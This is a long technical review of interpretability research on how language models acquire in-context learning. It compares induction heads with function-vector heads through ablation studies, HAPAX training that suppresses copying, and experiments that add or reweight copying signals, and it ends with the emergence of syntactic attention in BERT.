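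The function-vector score, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures a head's effect on the answer. Suppose the task is to name capitals. Researchers run the model on many prompts with ten correct pairs of countries and capitals, and record the head's average output. They then shuffle the capitals, so that Greece might go with Beijing, which keeps the format but hides the task. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the correct prompts:

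function-vector score = P(right answer with the average inserted) − P(right answer without it)

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" after "Egypt" from 2% to 7%, the score for that prompt is 0.05. The replacement is the only change to the run, so the head's average output must carry information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over many tasks. For the ablations, they scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others.

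They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and function-vector heads. In the largest Pythia model, which has 1,024 heads, that is about 20 of each. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The function-vector heads were also in slightly deeper layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

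### Excluding heads with both roles

Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, starting with those with the highest scores. They replaced each head's output with its average over the task prompts, which keeps what the head contributes to every prompt and removes what is specific to the current one. Their findings also held when they set the outputs to zero or substituted the output of another head. As a control, they disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen heads.

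The first ablations selected heads by score alone. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also did more harm than disabling random heads, as earlier studies had found. As more heads were disabled, the two effects became closer and the two groups shared more heads. When 20% of heads are disabled, each group in the largest Pythia model contains about 205 heads. The top 205 or so induction heads probably include most of the 20 strongest function-vector heads, since these usually rank high for induction too.

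Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, this time skipping any head in the top 2% for function vectors when they disabled induction heads, and taking the next one on the list instead. They likewise skipped the top 2% for induction when they disabled function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads now barely reduced few-shot accuracy, doing about as much harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The apparent importance of induction heads had come mostly from heads that scored high on both measures.

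The result depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect. Function-vector scores were very low in this model, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge. It has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head.

Exclusion also leaves open which function the tasks needed from a head that scores high on both measures, because disabling the head removes both functions. The results show that larger models can do without heads that specialise in induction, but they may still need induction itself.

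The choice of random heads may also be a problem. Induction heads are mostly in early and middle layers, where damage may affect more of the later computation. Yin and Steinhardt ran additional tests with random heads from particular layers. In its basic design, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) disables the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and compares the result with disabling the same number of random heads in that layer.

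### Why the two measures disagree

With the same exclusions, the token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads reduced it more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. In their smallest models, disabling either kind had little more effect than disabling random heads. This seems to conflict with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but they had not excluded heads with both roles, and their clearest results came from models without feed-forward layers.

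Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. A later experiment shows how this can happen. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusions on models of up to 3 billion weights and measured the damage at each position in a text. In their ordinary 3-billion-weight transformer, disabling function-vector heads raised the loss by an amount that soon levelled off with position. The damage from disabling induction heads kept growing but remained smaller. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so damage that is equal at both positions cancels out. This table illustrates the effect with made-up numbers.

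| Heads disabled | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Here, disabling the function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, but only disabling the induction heads changes the measure. The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. In all the models Kapl and colleagues trained at this size, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference shrank, because predictions early in the text improved more than later ones.

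The 2022 claim is therefore better supported for the measure Olsson and colleagues used than for few-shot learning. Their evidence that induction heads help models predict later tokens still holds, but in larger models, the ability to do a new task from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads.

### From one role to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also traced both kinds of head through training in the seven Pythia models. The induction heads appeared at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, close to the window in which Olsson and colleagues had seen their phase change. The induction scores rose steeply, then levelled off or fell slightly. The function-vector heads followed at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may have contributed to the initial rise in few-shot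 accuracy and function-vector heads to the later gains.

The function-vector heads that began as induction heads initially scored as high on induction as the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout, so none of them had changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

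Timing explains part of this one-way pattern. Function-vector scores were low until around step 16,000, so a head could have changed from a function-vector head to an induction head only after that, when induction scores had stopped rising.

The function-vector score may also detect the later role with a delay. A head can raise the probability of "Cairo" only if the model has learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt and later layers can use the head's information about the task. A head might therefore encode the task long before its score rises.

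### Testing the two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this change. The stepping-stone conjecture is that the heads replace induction with a better mechanism. The combination conjecture is that they keep performing induction alongside another mechanism.

The stepping-stone conjecture fits the heads that changed roles, the order in which the two kinds of head appeared, and the deeper position of the function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt also cite the small effect of disabling specialised induction heads as support, because a model with a better mechanism would no longer need the simpler one. But disabling these heads would also have little effect if the model had never needed them for these tasks.

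The stepping-stone conjecture doesn't fully explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. These heads apparently reached their final role without first being induction heads. They might still have depended on induction elsewhere in the network, for example by learning to use the output of induction heads in earlier layers. That would be a different kind of dependence from a head changing its own role.

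The combination conjecture explains why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object mainly that few-shot accuracy fell substantially even when they disabled only function-vector heads without significant induction scores. If accuracy depended on combining the two mechanisms, disabling these heads should have lowered it less. The objection is weaker than it seems, because "without significant induction scores" means only that a head was outside the top 2%. A head at the 93rd percentile qualifies and may still perform some induction.

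Evidence from translation suggests that a model may combine copying with information about the task by using several heads, without doing both in the same head. Feucht and colleagues compared function-vector heads with concept-induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens. When they transferred the heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another, the outputs of function-vector heads changed the language of the answer, while those of concept-induction heads changed its meaning. Disabling either kind led to the same drop in accuracy because translation needs both. Equal drops from ablation are therefore not enough to infer that two kinds of head do the same job.

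### The induction heads change during training

Ablating a finished model's induction heads tests the early phase only indirectly, because those heads may not be the ones that performed induction when the phase began. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion weights per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 7 billion weights for each token. The paper counts a head as an induction head if it attends to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

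At each checkpoint, the study tested every head from scratch. It then measured the overlap between the heads that passed when induction first appeared and those that passed at the end, dividing the number in both groups by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. These fractions are based on few heads, because the final groups had only three or four. In OLMo, the overlap was low because two heads joined the original one, which still passed at the end. In the other two models, strong heads lost the induction pattern. When OLMoE's two best early heads formed, they attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as strongly as to other positions, but by the end these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

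Ablations showed whether these heads still mattered. The table gives the change in accuracy on random sequences with a repeated token pair.

| Heads disabled | When induction appeared | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Pythia: final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 points |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
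| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 points | −4.3 points |

The three Pythia heads had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of any text, and induction no longer depended on them. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had begun to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. This helps with induction, so the model still relied on them. Another OLMoE head had never shown the induction pattern, but disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Ranking heads by induction score can therefore miss some that induction depends on.

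Accuracy at the end of training was only about 4% to 5%, so the study compared each result with several random ablations. It used one training run per model, and the heads that fall out of use might differ in other runs.

The study has two consequences for Yin and Steinhardt's conjectures. First, a falling induction score doesn't by itself show that a head has switched to a more capable mechanism, since the head may have become an attention sink. But the study did not measure function-vector scores, and it classified the heads on random tokens. A function-vector head might not be triggered by such text and might attend to the first token by default, so the same head could look like a sink in one study and a function-vector head in the other. Second, disabling the heads that are induction heads at the end of training misses many of the heads that produced the early phase. If Yin and Steinhardt's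 stepping-stone conjecture is right, their exclusion rule makes this more likely, because it leaves out the former induction heads that became the strongest function-vector heads.

### Models that reuse their layers

How much a finished model relies on induction heads also depends on how it acquired its depth. Kapl and colleagues compared their ordinary 36-layer transformer with a grown model and a looped model, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The grown model started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating the middle four, with the copies then training independently. The looped model had 28 different layers but ran eight of them twice for every prediction.

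In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest final induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Both had strong induction scores before the first duplication, so growth copied an early mechanism into much of the network.

In all three models, disabling function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads, which matches Yin and Steinhardt's earlier finding. But when Kapl and colleagues disabled larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one, and their token-loss differences also fell more. The effect of disabling induction heads can therefore change with the architecture, even among transformers of a given size trained on the same data.

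Growing a model is roughly the opposite of blocking the early phase, because it gives later layers ready-made induction heads. The grown model did better on few-shot tasks than the ordinary one, but its strongest function-vector heads had lower scores. Those scores might have been higher if induction heads readily developed into function-vector heads. Half of the grown model's twelve strongest function-vector heads came from two heads in the fourth of the original layers, whereas the two main sources of its induction heads were in the third.

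This is weak evidence against the stepping-stone conjecture. Duplication copies whole layers, including everything else they have learned, and the grown model spent part of its training with fewer layers. The function-vector ancestors could also have performed induction earlier. Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

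### What a low ablation cost leaves open

In larger models, ablating specialised induction heads has almost no effect on few-shot performance, for at least two possible reasons. Induction heads may have been a stepping stone that the model stopped using once function-vector heads formed. Or they may only resemble function-vector heads, because both depend on finding relevant earlier tokens, and the function-vector heads would have formed equally well without them. In both cases, the finished model can do few-shot tasks without its remaining induction heads.

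Yin and Steinhardt's proposed blocking experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing whether function-vector heads still form at the usual time when induction heads are missing during training. The combination conjecture predicts lasting damage to the heads that would normally perform both functions, because they would lack one of their components.

Yin and Steinhardt's closing questions include what would make induction heads necessary, if they are a precursor to function-vector heads. Their experiments had not yet shown that induction heads are necessary.

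## Training without the copying signal: suppressing the induction phase

Yin and Steinhardt had proposed removing induction heads during training to see what happens to function-vector heads. Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, which they first posted in November 2025 and have since revised. They kept the architecture unchanged but removed most of the reward for copying. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

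The experiment relies on two kinds of task. In an extractive task, the answer is somewhere in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the animal out of a list of words. A model that can't copy should do badly at these. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that the query doesn't contain, such as "Cairo" for Egypt. Abstractive tasks don't require copying, so they can show whether a model has to learn to copy first.

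### Which tokens count

Under the HAPAX rule, a token doesn't count in the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the text. Suppose every word is one token and capital letters don't matter:

The grey cat saw the grey dog and the grey cat ran.

The second "grey" doesn't count, because "the grey" has already occurred. The third "grey" and the second "cat" don't count either. The other nine words count. "The" occurs three times, but never twice after the same word, so an induction head could not have predicted it.

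In symbols, the rule masks position j if

(x₍ᵢ₋₁₎, xᵢ) = (x₍ⱼ₋₁₎, xⱼ) for some earlier position i

and the loss is the average over the remaining positions.

HAPAX penalises copying as well as withholding the reward for it, as the word "dog" shows. An induction head at the second "grey" would predict "cat", and this error counts. A token counts only if it has never followed its predecessor before, so copying an earlier continuation would be wrong for every token that counts. This penalty helps to explain several of the results below.

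The main models have 1 billion weights and follow Pythia's training settings, including its dataset, the Pile. They trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX masked 13.2 billion, or 31.7%. The total is about twice the recommended amount for a model of this size, according to a widely used estimate, but only about a seventh of the data in Pythia's full training run.

A stricter variant also masks near-repetitions. "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens, but a model represents them so similarly that one can serve as a copy of the other. The vectors that represent them have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The stricter variant treats two tokens as equal if their similarity is above 0.3. Şahin and colleagues chose this low threshold to be surer of removing the copying signal.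 It masks 52.5% of the tokens, including many that copying could not have predicted.

### How well the block worked

By step 5,000, HAPAX had suppressed most copying, while the random-masking control described earlier had left it intact. The loss on ordinary text at that step was 2.67 in the normal run, 2.70 with random masking and 3.76 with HAPAX. Training on fewer tokens therefore barely raised the loss, and the increase under HAPAX came from which tokens it left out. At the examined positions where copying can't predict the next token, the HAPAX model had a lower loss than the normal one.

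The HAPAX model's copying ability partly recovered later in training. Its accuracy at repeating random strings was about 86% below the normal model's at step 5,000 and 66% below at the end. With the stricter rule, final accuracy was 89% below the normal model's.

In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point reached a prefix-matching score (another name for the induction score) above 80%. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps instead of abruptly. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Lowering that probability is useful under the HAPAX training rule, which makes it wrong to copy the earlier continuation.

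Performance on extractive tasks fell, as expected. Şahin and colleagues tested 28 such tasks and found a statistically significant difference on 24, with the normal model doing better on 23 of those. When prompts asked for the first of three listed words, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. The block thus strongly affected behaviour as well as attention patterns, but neither copying nor prefix matching disappeared entirely.

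### Thirty-four abstractive tasks

The researchers then compared the two models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. They chose the examples at random for the standard evaluation, and for the target-excluded evaluation they chose only examples whose answers differed from the right answer to the query.

The second evaluation is necessary because some abstractive tasks have few possible answers. In one, the model must name the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four instruments. If all four were equally common, the right one would appear among five random examples 76% of the time. A model could then score well by repeating an answer from the prompt, without using any information about the musician.

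| Tasks | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentences and passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
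| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall, the HAPAX model scored 1.1 percentage points lower than the normal run on the standard evaluation, but 7 points higher on the target-excluded evaluation. It did significantly better than the normal model on 13 tasks and significantly worse on 9 in the standard evaluation. When the target was excluded, it did significantly better on 26 tasks and significantly worse on 2.

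The nine tasks on which HAPAX did significantly worse in the standard evaluation are mostly ones where answers repeat:

| Task | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| News topic | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Common-sense questions | 20.4% | 5.2% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| Musician's instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
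| Person's occupation | 18.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Second letter as a capital | 11.9% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Last letter as a capital | 9.3% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| First letter in lower case | 71.1% | 66.5% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Whole word in capitals | 78.2% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 59.0% |

The normal model's 23.9% on instruments fell to zero once the right answer was no longer in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of its standard score came from copying answers. Their explanation fits most of the table, but the target-excluded evaluation isn't neutral either. Every answer in a prompt follows the same punctuation, such as an opening quotation mark, so repeating an answer repeats a pair of tokens, which the HAPAX model has learned to avoid. This habit hurts it in the standard evaluation whenever the right answer has already appeared, but helps it when the target is excluded,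 because any answer already in the prompt is then wrong.

The effect is greatest with two labels, such as positive and negative. If the right label is "positive", all five examples in a target-excluded prompt are labeled "negative", so a model may get the answer right simply by avoiding repetition, while following the examples would make it wrong. This probably explains part of the HAPAX model's 36.8% on sentiment, so that figure is weak evidence that the model is better at identifying sentiment than the normal model.

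Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give the fairest comparison, because their results are nearly the same in both evaluations. On the past tense of verbs, the normal model scored 55.3% and the HAPAX model 78.2%. On plurals, the scores were 63.9% and 76.6%. HAPAX also did better on all four translation tasks where the difference was significant, though both models were poor at translation. The clearest counterexample is writing a whole word in capitals, where HAPAX scored 19 points below the normal model in both evaluations. Answers in the prompt can't explain this deficit, so suppressing the copying signal may have damaged something the task needs.

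Both models also used the examples at least somewhat, since five examples gave higher accuracy than one on most tasks. But many scores were low, and a task on which both models stay below 5% gives little evidence about whether the induction phase matters for doing it well.

### Timing and repeat runs

In the target-excluded evaluation, the blocked model showed no sign of a substantial delay. It began to improve at about the same time as the normal model. In two further pairs of runs with other random seeds, all four models scored below 3% until step 3,000, and then the blocked and normal models improved together.

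The extra runs used different graphics processors and a different number format, and stopped at step 18,000, so they aren't exact replications. But they reproduce the effect on the heads. Eight and nine heads scored above 80% in the two normal models, compared with one and two in the blocked ones.

Şahin and colleagues also trained one pair of models with 2.8 billion weights on 52.4 billion tokens. HAPAX scored higher than the normal model in both evaluations, with 25.2% against 23.0% in the standard one and 30.3% against 18.4% in the target-excluded one. It also scored higher on writing words in capitals, with 81.3% against 72.8%, so its deficit on that task at 1 billion weights may have been specific to that pair of models. HAPAX was still significantly worse on eight tasks in the standard evaluation, including sentiment, news topics, instruments and occupations.

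The stricter variant scored lower on average than the normal model. Its standard average was 10.9%, about half the normal model's, and its target-excluded average was 12.8%, compared with 15.1%. The score on plurals fell from 63.9% to 23.4%, but capitals of countries hardly changed (29.1%, against 29.6% in the normal model), and word translation improved. Since this variant masks more than half of all tokens, and the random-masking control matched only the milder rule, the losses could come from weaker copying or from less useful training data. Still, the results show that a model with very little copying ability can learn some abstractive tasks.

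### What the experiment refutes

Under these training conditions, the blocked models did not need the abrupt induction phase to learn the abstractive tasks that they learned. Their performance on those tasks improved even though the phase did not occur and strong induction heads were rare. It also improved on schedule, so the phase does not seem to help much either. As far as this experiment tests it, the induction phase is closer to a resemblance of the later capability than a stepping stone to it.

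The token-loss difference, the measure behind the 2022 claim that induction heads drive in-context learning, rose suddenly in the normal run and got worse in the HAPAX run, while abstractive accuracy increased in both. That measure alone would have suggested that HAPAX training harmed in-context learning. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the normal run too, which showed that the rise had reflected copying.

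The evidence that induction is a hindering phase is weaker, even though HAPAX often did better. HAPAX computes its loss only on tokens that the model can't copy, while almost a third of the loss terms in a normal run are for tokens that it could. The HAPAX model may simply have had more practice at the harder predictions. A random-masking run would not remove this advantage, because it would still leave many copyable tokens in the loss. That control also stopped at step 5,000, and the researchers used it to check copying and loss, so the final abstractive scores have no matched comparison.

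Another possible explanation is that the normal model learned the tasks where HAPAX did better just as well, but sometimes copied an earlier answer at test time instead of giving its own. Researchers could test this by disabling the normal model's induction heads on those tasks. If accuracy rose to the HAPAX level, the heads would be interfering with an ability that had formed normally. If it didn't, the difference in training would be more likely to have affected what the models learned.

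### Why copying is hard to remove

The main limit on the conclusion is that the experiment only partly suppressed induction. About a third of the normal copying ability survived, so the result can't show that a model with no induction at all would learn abstractive tasks.

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress the heads directly by adding a penalty for the prefix-matching pattern to the loss. When they measured the pattern on random strings, the model learned to avoid it on those strings but kept copying in natural text. When they measured it on the training text itself, the prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still repeat random strings, so checking only the attention scores would have wrongly suggested that the block had worked. The model had begun to read the information from a neighbouring position, where an earlier layer had evidently left a copy.

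Resetting the heads failed in a different way. In a model with 160 million weights, the researchers reset a head to random weights whenever its score went above 0.3, but the model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past gradients for those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose across the network. The network kept learning to copy as long as copying reduced the loss, so the researchers decided to change that incentive instead.

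Even without the incentive, some prefix matching is likely to arise. It depends on previous-token heads, which a model also needs for other purposes, such as assembling multi-token words. Once each position carries a record of the token before it, later heads can match on that record more or less by accident. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of one layer with previous-token heads from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but the heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. The heads whose scores rose also included two of the HAPAX model's top three. Apparently, their random starting weights made these heads more likely to develop prefix matching.

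Blocking induction completely would therefore require suppressing previous-token heads as well, which would damage many other functions. If the model then failed to learn abstractive tasks, it would be unclear whether those tasks depend on induction or on something else that previous-token heads do.

Disabling just the top two previous-token heads after training reduced the normal model's accuracy almost to zero. The HAPAX model lost less accuracy, and the stricter variant lost less still. The normal model relied heavily on these heads, but training with a different incentive produced models that depended on them less. This hints that the two kinds of experiment can have very different outcomes.

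### Do function-vector heads need induction heads?

Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model. As in normally trained models, disabling them harmed performance on abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Concept-induction heads, which copy meanings, also developed much as usual.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Yin and Steinhardt's stepping-stone conjecture, in which function-vector heads can form only by way of strong induction heads. Far fewer heads went through a strong induction stage, yet the function-vector mechanism still appeared. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that function-vector heads work by combining task information with ordinary copying, since copying was much weaker without a comparable drop in accuracy on most abstractive tasks.

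But HAPAX does not rule out a weaker version of the stepping-stone hypothesis, in which a head could have used weak prefix matching as a starting point for its later role without ever becoming a strong copier. HAPAX mainly suppressed the copying of the token the heads found, and was less effective at stopping them from finding it. To test the weaker version, researchers would have to trace the prefix-matching score of each function-vector head in the finished HAPAX model back through the checkpoints. If a head's score never rose above that of a typical head, that head at least skipped the induction stage.

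Both routes may also exist. In normal training, function-vector heads may develop from induction heads because those are the closest starting point available. When there are few induction heads, function-vector heads may develop from something else. Yin and Steinhardt's observation that some heads change roles would then correctly describe normal training, but function-vector heads could form without that change.

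The main HAPAX run ended soon after the point in training at which function-vector heads had appeared in the Pythia models. In Pythia, these heads kept strengthening for the rest of training. The HAPAX run therefore shows that they can form without the induction phase, but not whether they eventually become as strong.

### Adding copying to the training data

If the induction phase drove few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. The researchers mixed synthetic snippets into natural text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models were trained on snippets with the second half reversed, or on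 a mixture of the two kinds. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

The extra copying did not help. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 1-billion-weight models averaged between 23.6% and 24.3%, whatever their training data. On 19 simple tasks with ten examples per prompt, the model trained only on natural text scored 20.0%, compared with 15.2% for the one trained with repeated snippets. The models trained on the other two mixtures scored 14.7% and 14.9%.

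Nine of the 19 tasks are abstractive, such as changing a word to capitals or naming the next day of the week. Their average score fell from 19.8% to 13.8% with repeated snippets. The average for the ten extractive tasks fell from 20.3% to 16.4%, so practice at repeating random strings did not improve even the ability to select an item from a list.

At 1 billion weights, the repeated snippets didn't produce stronger induction heads, so this result doesn't show that stronger heads are useless or harmful for few-shot learning. The model trained on natural text alone had the higher peak scores, and among the top heads in each layer, 12 had a positive score, compared with 6 in the model trained with repeated snippets. The snippets worked better in the two smaller sizes, where strong induction heads appeared two or three layers closer to the input, but few-shot performance didn't improve consistently.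 The small models are therefore better evidence that more induction activity doesn't bring more few-shot learning, although they scored only about 4% to 10% on the 19 tasks.

The models trained with snippets may also have done worse on the 19 tasks because the snippets displaced natural text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 14.9 on held-out natural text for the 1-billion-weight models trained with snippets and 14.1 for the model trained without them. A control with snippets of random tokens that never repeat would displace just as much text without teaching copying. If the control did as badly on the 19 tasks, the copying itself would not be the cause.

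The researchers also disabled the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer of the finished models. In the 1-billion-weight model trained on natural text alone, the score on the 19 tasks fell by 19.5% of its value, against 4.0% when random heads were disabled. In the model trained with repeated snippets, the falls were 14.5% and 2.6%. They infer that natural text concentrated the useful work in fewer heads, while the snippets produced more redundant ones. This result doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that specialised induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy, because the ablation did not exclude heads that also score high for function vectors, and more than half of the tasks are extractive.

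### Turning induction up and down

HAPAX identifies copyable tokens from the text alone, whereas Wang and Murfet identify them from how a trained model's heads respond to each token. For example, in an abstract about the enzyme phospholipase, the tokens most closely tied to the induction mechanism were parts of rare biological terms, from their second appearance onwards.

They gave such tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss and trained four small models with each weight. The models had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Higher weights sped up their formation, raised their scores and increased their number, from one or two in a normal model to often three at a weight of 4.

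Testing a range of weights makes the link between the training signal and the mechanism more convincing than a single blocked run would. But the intervention had side effects. At a weight of 0, the heads also responded differently to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The loss on the original text was lowest with normal weights and highest at 0. At weights of 0 and 2, it began to diverge from the normal run around when induction heads usually form, and at 4 it diverged earlier. Strengthening the mechanism beyond its usual level thus made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, much as the added snippets did.

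Wang and Murfet measured the heads and the loss but not few-shot tasks, so their experiment shows how to control the early phase but does not test what depends on it. Their block seems more complete than that of HAPAX, but a two-layer model has few other routes for copying. A larger model might develop such routes, as the models with penalised attention did. A fair test would repeat the reweighting in a model large enough to learn abstractive tasks, with a control that gives the same weights to unrelated tokens. The computation required is an obstacle, since measuring the responses for this experiment took about 500 times as much as training one of the small models. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the responses.

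## Syntactic attention in BERT: blocking the early phase impairs grammar

The HAPAX models learned many abstractive tasks without the induction phase. But in an earlier paper (first posted in September 2023 and last revised in March 2025), Chen and colleagues suppressed an early attention pattern in BERT, and the resulting models were worse at grammar. They concluded that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability.

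BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides, whereas models like Pythia predict each token only from what came before. (HAPAX masks the loss rather than the text.) Chen and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and trained a 12-layer version on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 256 passages of 512 tokens at each step. That comes to about 13 billion tokens by step 100,000, although the paper's table gives 13 million, apparently by mistake.

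### Measuring attention and grammar

In a common way of describing grammar, every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, its parent. In "She builds ugly nests", the word "ugly" depends on "nests", which it describes, and "nests" depends on "builds", as its object. Words linked this way are syntactic neighbours, even if they are not side by side. If "nests" is hidden, its neighbours "builds" and "ugly" are good clues to it. During training, some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one kind of link, such as that between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

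They measured it with a parse score, the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). For each head, they took the word with the strongest attention link to a given word, in either direction, as the head's guess at the parent. For each kind of grammatical link, they then kept the head that guessed best:

UAS = (words whose parent the best head for that link finds) / (all words with a parent)

They calculated it on 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal.

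The grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is acceptable:

- These patients do respect themselves.
- These patients do respect himself.

To score a sentence, the researchers hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden tokens:

sentence score = Σ log P(token i, given all the other tokens)

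The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence scores higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts human accuracy at close to 0.9 and the best result for a model trained on only 10 million words at 0.81.

Chen and colleagues also used GLUE, a collection of general language-understanding tasks. Models receive some further training on each GLUE task before being tested on it, but none before being tested on BLiMP.

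### Attention changes before grammar does

The early phase here is the formation of syntactic attention, and the target capability is the grammatical ability that BLiMP measures. In normal training, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 with all three random seeds. The parse score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

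Chen and colleagues ruled out two ways in which the jumps could be artefacts. The jumps appeared in continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the correct word, so they can't be explained by right-or-wrong scoring, which can make accuracy jump when the underlying probabilities change gradually. They also remained when the researchers measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large weight changes can't explain them.

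Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found a similar jump when they varied the amount of data instead of the training time. They trained a smaller BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five runs per size, and evaluated the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. The parse score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, so the abruptness doesn't come only from the course of training. But they did not suppress syntactic attention, so their experiment doesn't show that grammar depends on it. Syntactic attention and grammar might each emerge separately once there is enough data.

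Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, looked for the same order of events in models that predict the next token. In the Pythia models, the parse score rose at about 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. The order was less clear in their small versions of GPT-2. BLiMP accuracy in these models began rising at about 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million, when syntactic attention formed, and then rose again. So these models had learned some of what BLiMP tests before syntactic attention appeared.

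### The penalty term and its sign

To control the early phase, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of syntactic neighbours in the passage, which an automatic parser identified. For each pair,

γ(i, j) = strongest attention from i to j in any head + strongest attention from j to i in any head

Training lowers the total loss. If λ is positive, attention between syntactic neighbours raises the loss, so training suppresses that attention. If λ is negative, the same attention lowers the loss, so training promotes it.

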